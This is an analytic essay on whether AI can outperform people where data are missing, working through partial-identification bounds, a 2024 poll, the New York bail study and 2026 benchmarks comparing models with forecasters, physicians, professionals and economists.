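In the clinic example, somebody eventually found out who was ill, but decision-makers often never get that kind of information, for example when people decline to answer surveys or drop out of trials. In a paper released in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, Dominitz and Manski argue that today's dominant kind of AI, which learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data, is not on a path to outperform people where evidence is missing.

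### What a gap in the data leaves open

Some uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. A pollster who interviews 4,000 people instead of 1,000 halves the random sampling error. An identification problem, by contrast, is a gap in knowledge that more data of the same kind would not close. If a third of households refuse to report their income, a survey ten times as large will get ten times as many refusals and still not show what the refusers earn. Dominitz and Manski report that over 40% of income answers are missing from the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey. The survey's overall response rate fell from close to 90% to 67.1% in about a decade.

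Manski showed in 1989 how much one can still learn. Let y be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let z be 1 for people whose outcome we see and 0 for everybody else. The average over the whole population is

E(y) = E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1) + E(y | z = 0) · P(z = 0).

Here E(y | z = 1) is the average among the people we see and P(z = 1) is their share of the population. The data supply every term except E(y | z = 0), the average among the people we don't see. That average can't be below 0 or above 1, and substituting those two extremes gives the bounds:

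- lowest possible average: E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1)
- highest possible average: E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1) + P(z = 0)

The upper and lower bounds differ by P(z = 0), the share of cases with unseen outcomes. Suppose a city council asks 1,000 parents whether they support closing the schools. If 600 answer and 70% of them say yes, the council knows of 420 supporters but doesn't know the views of the 400 parents who didn't answer, so support among all 1,000 lies between 42% and 82%. The range would be the same if the council asked 100,000 parents and got the same response rate and share of yes answers.

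The usual solution is to assume that the missing answers resemble the ones received. Data are "missing at random" if whether we see an outcome is unrelated to the outcome itself, usually among people who share recorded characteristics such as age. If the parents' answers are missing at random, support among the 400 who didn't answer is also 70%, and the range shrinks to a single number. The survey can't confirm this assumption, because checking it directly would require the missing answers.

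The alternative is partial identification, in which the researcher starts from the bounds, adds only assumptions that seem believable, and reports the remaining range. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but by Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" they also make the conclusion less believable.

### A poll that reached 1.4% of voters

Conclusions from election polls can depend heavily on assumptions about missing data. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still Donald Trump's opponent. The pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.36%. Trump had 49% and Biden 41%. With undecided voters excluded, as is usual, Trump's share was 49/90, or 54.4%. The standard formula gives a margin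 of sampling error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

That margin covers only random sampling error. If nothing is known about the 98.64% who did not respond, Trump's true share could be as low as 0.544 × 0.0136 = 0.0074 and as high as 0.0074 + 0.9864 = 0.9938. Each row of the table below adds a different assumption about the non-respondents.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Trump's possible share of all voters |
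|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 99.4% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 30.3% to 69.8% |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents', and no higher | 44.5% to 54.4% |
| Their support is within 5 points of respondents', in either direction | 49.5% to 59.3% |
| Their support is the same as respondents' (missing at random) | 54.4% |

The range in the five-point row is 54.4% plus or minus 5 × 0.9864, or 4.9 points. It runs from a slight Biden lead to a Trump lead of almost 19 points, even though five points seems a modest difference between people who talk to pollsters and people who don't. The poll establishes a Trump lead only if non-respondents' support for him was less than about 4.5 points below respondents' support.

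The 10-point row reflects a belief that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to respond. The midpoint of its range is 49.5%, so a poll that newspapers would report as a nine-point Trump lead becomes a near tie. A forecaster who makes no assumptions and wants to keep the largest possible error small, the reasoning behind minimax regret, should report the midpoint of the full range, 50.1%, with a margin of 49.3 points. Interviewing millions more people at the same response rate would not change that margin.

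Pollsters usually respond to low response rates by weighting. If young people are 10% of respondents but 20% of voters, each young respondent counts double. Weighting corrects for non-response only if respondents and non-respondents within each group have the same preferences. Without some knowledge of the non-respondents, weighting doesn't narrow the range of possible results, because each group's range is as wide as its non-response rate, and averaging the groups gives the original 0.7% to 99.4%.

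A pollster could reasonably reply that this range ignores a great deal of evidence, since polls don't miss by 40 points. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to narrow the range by justifying a limit on how different non-respondents can be. They consider one possible source for that limit, an analysis of 4,221 state-level polls from the last three weeks before elections between 1998 and 2014. Old polls are a guide to new ones only if roughly the same kinds of people still avoid pollsters. Dominitz and Manski think pollsters might do better by following up some non-respondents and comparing the results with election returns.

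### Outcomes that nobody could have seen

A survey could in principle reach everyone, but it would still lack some of the evidence an official needs to know the effect of a decision. If a city closes its schools, nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed open.

Suppose 100 similar cities face the same outbreak. Forty close their schools, and hospitals in 4 of them run out of beds. Sixty keep their schools open, and hospitals in 18 of them run out. If all 100 had closed their schools, between 4 and 64 would have run out, because the outcomes of the other 60 under closure are unknown. If all 100 had kept them open, between 18 and 58 would have run out. Closing every school instead of none could have reduced the number of cities that ran out by as many as 54 or increased it by as many as 46. This range always spans 100 cities, however many close their schools, because only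 one of each city's two possible outcomes is observed. For the same reason, the range always includes no effect, so with a yes-or-no outcome the data alone can never show that a measure helps.

If the outcomes are missing at random, closing schools spares 20 of 100 cities, the difference between 30% and 10%. But the cities that closed their schools may have been richer, or acted because their doctors were already worried. A trial that assigned closures by coin toss would make the assumption believable. Dominitz and Manski accept this for ideal trials but note that few real trials are ideal, because people drop out or don't follow their assigned treatment. The council would still have to decide whether results from other places apply to its own city.

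### The argument and its premises

Dominitz and Manski's case against machine superiority has four premises:

1. In decisions under uncertainty, intelligence lies in specifying a realistic state space, one that leaves out neither real possibilities nor reliable information.
2. When evidence is missing, the data alone leave the state space very wide, so narrowing it takes credible assumptions or a different kind of data.
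3. Machine learning mostly handles missing data by assuming that they are missing at random.
4. Recording more variables does not make that assumption true.

They conclude that machines of the present type will not do better than people at developing credible assumptions.

**Intelligence as a realistic state space.** Dominitz and Manski call an overly small state space "incredible certitude" and an overly large one "nihilism". They exclude speed of calculation from intelligence, since nobody thinks an abacus is more intelligent than its owner. Their emphasis on the state space is defensible, because adding one possible outbreak to the council's list changed its choice. But they admit that "credible" and "realistic" have no agreed definition, so telling an intelligent decision-maker to be realistic only replaces one vague term with another. The Bayesian notion of a credible set does not help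 compare state spaces, because probabilities must sum to one, so adding a possibility lowers the credibility of the old ones even without evidence against them.

This gap weakens their conclusion. Without a measure of credibility, nobody can show that a machine's assumptions are no better than a person's. Sometimes, though, the missing answers can be obtained later. A researcher could ask an economist and an AI system to state a range for the non-respondents in fifty surveys, then pay for a thorough follow-up in each. If their ranges were equally narrow and the economist's contained the truth more often, the economist was better at estimating the missing answers. This test couldn't cover the outcome of a choice a city didn't make, but it would make part of the claim checkable.

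Dominitz and Manski start from the premise that missing evidence calls for either credible assumptions or a different kind of data. This is hard to dispute, since the missing values are by definition not in the existing data. When they turn to machines, however, they discuss almost exclusively the assumptions. A machine that designed surveys and trials could obtain the other kind of data. If it reached half of the 400 parents who did not respond, the range of possible support would narrow from 40 points to 20 with no new assumption. A machine that could do this more cheaply than people would have an advantage even if its assumptions were no better than theirs. This advantage would be limited because some parents will refuse any caller, and no follow-up can show what would have happened if a city had acted differently.

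Dominitz and Manski found that published work in machine learning handles missing data with older statistical methods, which delete incomplete records, weight the complete ones or fill the gaps with invented values. Software that repairs CT scans partly obscured by metal implants, for example, fills the gaps. They found no use of weaker assumptions that lead to a range of possible answers, though they acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods.

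People adopted the same habit first. The statistician Donald Rubin popularised the term "missing at random" in 1976, and the pollsters in the example above are human. This premise supports only the conclusion that machines are not better, which is all that Dominitz and Manski claim. It gives no reason to think people are better, unless "people" means econometricians who specialise in partial identification, and most human forecasters would fail that comparison too.

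The evidence also concerns how researchers train predictive models, not what a language-model agent (a system that can write and run code and carry out tasks in several steps) does when a user gives it a survey. Such an agent can read about partial identification and compute the bounds with a few lines of code. Dominitz and Manski mention language models only in a remark about "hallucinations". Their doubt about credible assumptions still applies, because an agent that can compute a range may still have no good reason for choosing five points over fifteen, but that doubt needs other evidence.

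**Why more variables are not enough.** Rubin argued that as researchers record more background variables, any difference between respondents and non-respondents becomes more likely to show up in those variables. Manski replied that this may be true in some settings but is not true in general. An invented survey shows how an extra variable can do harm:

| Age | Asked | Answered | Support among those who answered | Support among those who did not |
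|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 100 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Everyone | 200 | 100 | 58% | 58% |

Across the two age groups combined, the answers are missing at random, so the simple average of 58% is correct. An analyst who weights the groups equally, to match the population, gets 70%, because the few older people who answered were unusually keen. The example depends on a coincidence, and in practice extra variables often help, but it shows that a long list of variables can't by itself justify assuming that answers are missing at random.

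Long lists also cause a second problem, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide people into more than a million types, so a survey of 1,532 people includes nobody of most types. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that extra dimensions could be "a blessing", and Dominitz and Manski trace much of the field's confidence to that view. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, often predicts well with thousands of variables, but theorists explain this by assuming that the true relationship is built from simpler parts, each involving only a few variables. This is another assumption, and a large dataset does not guarantee that it holds.

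The argument holds as a warning against expecting more data to solve a problem it can't solve. It is weaker as a forecast, because it rests on a field's current habits, which can change. Dominitz and Manski do not rule out a new approach to uncertainty that people can't yet imagine, though they firmly believe the current path will not lead to one.

### How well models choose assumptions and experiments

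Three tests from 2026 provide evidence on whether newer systems can do what the argument doubts. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 174 questions about cause and effect, with 139 real datasets from political science papers and textbooks. For each question, the model had to name a research design (a set of assumptions under which the question can be answered from the data), specify its details, and then estimate the effect.

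GPT-5.3 named the right type of design in 81.0% of cases but got every detail right in only 37.9%. Its most common fault, in 42 cases, was leaving out variables that the analysis had to adjust for. In 24 cases it treated an observational study as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, although the description included 25 characteristics of the children but no statement that the treatment was assigned at random. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. This is the strongest form of the mistake that Dominitz and Manski warn about. However, all 24 cases concern the same programme of home visits, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 24 separate ones.

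The 37.9% probably understates the model's ability. In 28 cases it chose the right design but gave the wrong technical name to the quantity it was estimating. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval 83.3% of the time, and it found a clear effect in the wrong direction in only two cases. Sawarni and colleagues accept one correct design per question, though they acknowledge that several may be defensible. They also ask for a single estimate with a standard error, which all five types of design they cover produce. A model that answered "between −54 and 46" would fail, even where that was the most honest answer, so the benchmark can't measure the skill that Dominitz and Manski value most.

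*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find new evidence for themselves. It uses simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped for a hidden reason. An agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. It succeeds if the repair recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and its account of the causes is mostly right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in less than 4%.

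Gemini did far better when Chen and colleagues posed the causal question for it. It correctly answered 96% of a set of simple questions about named causes and effects, and Opus 5.5 answered 98%. Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% with the same agent design, so skill at repairs does not guarantee skill at answering causal questions. In one group of repair problems, a selection process had filtered the records that agents could observe, which is a simple case of missing data. Agents could get around the missing data by running experiments instead of relying on the records. Opus 5.5 found a working repair for these problems 58% of the time, Astra 56% and Sol 50%. All three succeeded at most 6% of the time on problems with two independent causes.

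In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and Shen (2026) also found that choosing experiments is harder than interpreting them. They traced 94.5% of their agents' mistakes to designing experiments and the rest to drawing conclusions from the results.

These results support part of the objection to Dominitz and Manski. Some agents can obtain the new kind of evidence needed when data are missing, but even the best one fails more often than it succeeds when it has to work out what to look for. Both sets of simulations remove the background knowledge that people use to judge whether an assumption is plausible. Chen and colleagues gave the controls realistic names but assigned their effects at random, and Liu and colleagues removed all clues about the subject. The tests therefore show much less about how well models judge credibility than about how well they experiment. They also score models against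 an answer key or a scripted procedure, so they don't show how a trained economist would do on the same problems.

### When a human decision hides the outcome

Comparisons of people with machines also suffer from missing evidence, because in many settings whether we learn the outcome depends on what the person decided. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a machine learns from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever officials or firms screen people.

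In the clinic from the previous section, the doctor flagged 270 of 1,000 people and the machine flagged 105, including 63 whom the doctor had also flagged. Suppose the clinic gives a conclusive test only to people the doctor flags. It then learns that 36 of the 207 people flagged by the doctor alone are ill, but not how many of the 42 flagged by the machine alone are, so it can't fully compare the two.

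Where the doctor and the machine agree, they make the same errors, so the comparison depends only on the two groups where they disagree. Suppose a missed illness is as bad as ten false alarms. Among the 207 people only the doctor flagged, the doctor raised 171 false alarms and the machine missed 36 illnesses, a loss of 360, so the doctor leads by 189. If none of the 42 people only the machine flagged is ill, the machine raised 42 false alarms and the doctor's lead grows to 231. If all 42 are ill, the doctor missed them all and the machine leads by 231. The two are level if exactly 21 are ill, and the clinic doesn't know whether the number is higher or lower.

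An analyst might fill the gap by assuming that people the machine flags are equally likely to be ill whether or not the doctor flagged them. Among the 63 people whom both flagged, 86% were ill. Applying that rate to the 42 whom the machine flagged and the doctor cleared gives 36 ill people and puts the machine ahead by 165. In the earlier example, however, only 6 of the 42 were ill, which put the doctor ahead by 165. The assumption failed because the doctor had reasons for clearing those 42 people.

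The gap does not always matter. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the machine is ahead by at least 93 even if all of the 42 are healthy, so the bounds are enough to settle the comparison without assuming who was ill.

### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to solve this problem with real decisions concerns judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on cases the city's courts heard between 2008 and 2013, using only information the judges had at the bail hearing. The law makes the decision depend on a prediction, which in New York is whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial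 Data*). But a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so the data include outcomes only for people whom judges released.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a group of lenient judges and a group of strict judges each see 1,000 defendants, and random assignment makes the two sets of defendants alike. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 144 fail to appear. Now suppose the algorithm jails the 100 it considers riskiest among the 900 the lenient judges released. If 60 of those 100 had failed to appear, the remaining 800 include 120 failures. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judges, with 24 fewer failures, and the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

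The data can show what would happen if the algorithm jailed people whom a lenient judge released, but not if it released the 100 people whom even the lenient judges jailed. If everyone went free, the number of failures among the lenient judges' defendants could be anywhere from 180 to 280. The strict judges' data alone would give a wider range, from 144 to 344, which is why lenient decision-makers are so useful to researchers.

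In a policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives these figures as 24.7% and 41.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while jailing a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were informative.

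Evaluating a policy that releases people whom judges jailed requires an assumption about how those people would have behaved. Judges see things that court records omit, perhaps a defendant's manner or whether relatives came to the hearing. If judges use such clues well, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with similar records, and an analyst who assumes the two groups are alike will exaggerate the algorithm's advantage. If the clues are mostly noise, the assumption causes little error. The finding about noise therefore matters to the headline result.

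Comparing judges also works only for defendants about whom judges disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of producing an outcome. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, nobody learns how such defendants behave when released. The paper proposes training the machine on human decisions where people are very confident, and on outcomes everywhere else. This may be sensible for a system in use, but it makes the machine agree with people where nobody can check whether they are right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that where the outcome is unknown, researchers can compare a prediction only with the human decision, and that every method of filling in the outcome relies on assumptions nobody can verify. That is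 right about defendants whom all judges would jail, but too pessimistic about those whom some judges release, since random assignment to judges provides real outcomes for people like them.

Other critics question whether the algorithm and the judges had the same objective. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged that judges may care about racial inequity, or care more about violent crimes than other crimes, so a judge who does worse on overall crime may do better by another standard. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that the case for individual decisions by judges is stronger when relevant information, including morally relevant information, is unavailable for training an algorithm.

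*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies a narrower question about the same courts: how much of the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants came from judges' decisions, and how much from differences in risk. Misconduct is observed only among released defendants, so a simple comparison can't separate the two. The paper uses the random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk in each group, and attributes two-thirds of the gap to the release decisions.

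Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Rambachan stresses that replacing the judges with algorithms would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

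The bail study fits Dominitz and Manski's argument better than its headline result suggests. The algorithm made the predictions, but the comparison was credible because the economists realised that the way courts assign cases made strict and lenient judges comparable. If a machine found such an opportunity unaided, that would be evidence against the argument. In the tests by Sawarni and colleagues, 22 questions depended on a similar source of chance variation. GPT-5.3 identified the type of design in 19 of them and got every detail right in 8. One of its failures involved a study of how growing up with sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles. The original researchers had used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is nearly random. GPT-5.3 missed this and treated adjusting for the recorded variables as sufficient.

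## How machines and people compare when both are tested

Psychologists compared people with formulas long before language models existed. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which a professional and a simple statistical rule had predicted the same thing, such as whether a student would pass a course. The rule did at least as well in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%.

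Most of the professionals were ordinary practitioners, and they fell further behind the rules when the evidence included a clinical interview. But these rules could only weigh facts that a person had already chosen and coded, and each answered one narrow question. The algorithm in the New York bail study was far more elaborate but had the same limits. A language model can read the raw material itself and answer questions nobody prepared it for, so researchers now compare people and machines on a much wider range of work. How much each result means depends on who the people were, whether they had their usual tools, time and information, and whether anyone counted the cost.

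### Forecasting world events

Forecasts are easier to score than most judgements because their outcomes eventually become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores answers to new questions about the future as events settle them. Half the score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and interest rates, and half from "market" questions taken from prediction platforms. The main human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

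The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, reports that superforecasters still predicted events more accurately than the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the benchmark, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two scores correspond to typical misses of about 28 and 32 percentage points. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

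By July 2026, AI systems had almost closed the gap with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. These findings do not show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

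The human results in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with systems that answered other questions later. It acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that they faced a large batch of questions under severe time limits and did not work in teams, although research has found that they do best in teams. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the complaint is reasonable. ForecastBench compares machines with some of the best human forecasters, who were working in worse conditions than usual, and its scores leave out cost.

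Some AI systems also receive the current prediction market price with each question. That price is itself a forecast, since a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 copied the prices it was given, with a correlation of 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the prices they had received. It found that 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for luck across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. On market questions, the best system matches the best people, but neither clearly improves on the market price.

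Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, gives people and machines the same questions at the same time. For its spring 2026 tournament, it compared ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, with the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. The bots are programs that gather news and use language models to make forecasts. Both teams forecast 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combined each team's answers, usually by taking the median.

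On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. The bot team averaged −1.25, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. A year earlier the score was −20, or about 18% less. The 95% confidence interval for 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' remaining lead could be due to chance.

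The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Scores in the four earlier rounds were between −8.9 and −20 and did not improve steadily, so a single close result deserves some caution.

The human side of this test was close to ideal, with top forecasters answering the same questions as the machines and pooling their answers. They also had their usual tools, which now include language models, as the Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out. Forecasts counted as human are therefore often produced partly by machines.

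On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to everyone, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such wins to exhibition matches. I would give these wins less weight than the 99-question comparison, because finishing first in a large field usually takes luck as well as skill.

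The machines' clearest advantage is cost, which neither Metaculus contest takes into account. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If a city wanted a weekly forecast of hospital admissions in each of 50 districts, it would need 2,600 forecasts a year, which would cost $26 million at $10,000 each or $13,000 at $5 each. A small human lead in accuracy would rarely justify the higher price, though it might for a single very important decision.

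### Diagnosis and treatment

Tests of AI in medicine used to rely on edited textbook cases. A study published in Science in April 2026 also had a model diagnose emergency patients from their real hospital records. The model was a preview version of OpenAI's o1, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The study used the charts of 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, so the gap is about nine people.

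Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the study compared the model with two experienced physicians. Two doctors can't represent the average physician, let alone the best. The two physicians also worked from written records, whereas a doctor in an emergency department can see how a patient breathes and moves, ask another question or order another test. However, the model was well behind the strongest available by the time the study appeared.

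Deciding how to manage an illness is a different skill from diagnosing it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians and AI systems on about 150 primary-care cases, including which tests they would order and which treatment they would start. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Doctorina is a specialised clinical system, and the other AI systems are general-purpose models.

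| | Choice of tests | First treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Evaluators judged 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Opus's and 14.0% of Gemini's. The specialised system had no clear advantage over Opus. The physicians' ratings were spread across all five grades, so their best answers were much better than their average of 66.9 in the table. Comparing written plans may also favour machines, because busy doctors rarely write out every step and evaluators tend to reward completeness.

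In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 60 outpatient cases to 16 language models and 60 practising physicians. Five senior experts scored the anonymised answers on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment. The strongest general-purpose models scored higher than the physicians, particularly on medical advice and principles of treatment. The scores measure agreement with senior practitioners, so they do not show whose patients would have recovered sooner.

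The primary-care scores have the same limitation. An expert can judge a plan immediately, but the patient's health a year later isn't known yet, and it depends on whether the patient takes the tablets and comes back. None of these medical scores includes the cost of the doctor's time or the machine's.

### Professional work judged against professionals

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, which tests whether models can do work that people now pay for. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including legal, financial and administrative work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks. Graders from the same occupations compared a professional's work with a model's without knowing which was which.

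CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts’ work quality* reports that, at launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or drew 47% of comparisons on 220 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%. In later results, several models passed 50%, and the best won or drew about 74%. The models were compared with experienced professionals doing ordinary work, which is a higher standard than the average worker but not the best in the field.

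Newer rankings reveal less about how models compare with people. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adapted GDPval into a contest between models and rates them with the Elo system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, nine points ahead of the next model, which means that graders would prefer its work over the next model's about 51% of the time. No person has a rating on this scale, so it can't show how far any model is ahead of or behind a professional. Newer models also don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to losing about 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

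The headline claim is that models can finish some of these tasks about 100 times faster than experts and far more cheaply. That comparison counts only the time and price of running the model, not of writing the instructions or having a person check that the output is right.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test made up of 240 projects from the freelance market, in fields including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

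In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 projects, up from a best score of 2.5% when the index launched less than a year earlier. The freelancers had worked on real commissions with their own tools and the normal amount of time. Each AI system had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

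If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each success. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects were worth $144,000 in total, which averages about $600 each. The real cost is lower than $36,000 because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would still have to inspect all 240 results to find the 38 good ones.

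That inspection is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its pass rate was about the same as people's. It was far too generous to newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image-generated picture of a bathroom with a crude 3D model that did not match it. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the model in the right software, and using such software is one of the things current agents do worst.

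The same generation of technology wins or draws most comparisons on GDPval but fails five in six of the freelance projects. The GDPval results are mainly documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while the freelance projects often require skilled use of graphical software. The length of the work does not seem to explain the difference, since success on the freelance projects did not fall as the time a human needed rose. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that both tests use well-defined and largely self-contained tasks. A person has already found out what the client wants, which in many jobs is much of the work, so even a score of 100% would not show that a machine could do the whole job.

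### Running a research project

Research doesn't come with that kind of brief, so someone has to pick a question, find data that could answer it, choose a method, and notice when a result looks wrong. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, started a project in which AI agents do all of this with public data on government policies. One of its papers found that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially lowered investment in construction.

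*The Economist* examined the quality of such work in November 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times republished. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI checker over 1,000 of the project's papers. All of them contained errors, and 842 contained at least one severe error, some of which invalidated the main result. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research, also chose 100 papers at random from those that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. About one in ten contained at least one grave error.

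The 84% and 10% figures are not directly comparable because the checks differed. The first used a single AI checker, while the second used several AI models followed by a human reviewer who looked over the serious errors. Nobody has shown that "severe" in the first check means the same as "grave" in the second. If the first checker raises false alarms, the 84% is too high, and people would need to check a sample of its findings to estimate by how much. The automated judge of freelance work erred in the opposite direction, so the direction of any error here is uncertain.

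The AI papers also came straight from the agents, whereas referees and editors had selected the human papers, which their authors had usually revised for years. Suppose economists submit 1,000 papers and 400 contain a grave error. If journals accept 6% of the sound papers and 1% of the flawed ones, they publish 36 sound papers and 4 flawed ones. One in ten published papers is then flawed, compared with two in five submissions. The Refine result therefore describes some of the best human work, after selection and revision. A fair test would run AI papers and unfiltered human drafts through the same checkers, with their origin hidden.

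The article also cites a comparison of the project's papers with published ones, which found that the human advantage was mostly in the ideas rather than the execution. In an experiment on economic theory, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but does not reliably replace the human judgement needed to find it. Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The AI papers did better in fields with a large existing literature than in fields with a small one, while the human papers did equally well in both. This result is weaker than the other two because an AI referee may favour the kind of paper that AI writes.

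Machines do much better when a person supplies the question and the method. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI systems reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results disagreed with the published ones, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often. With better models, the researchers were more often at fault.

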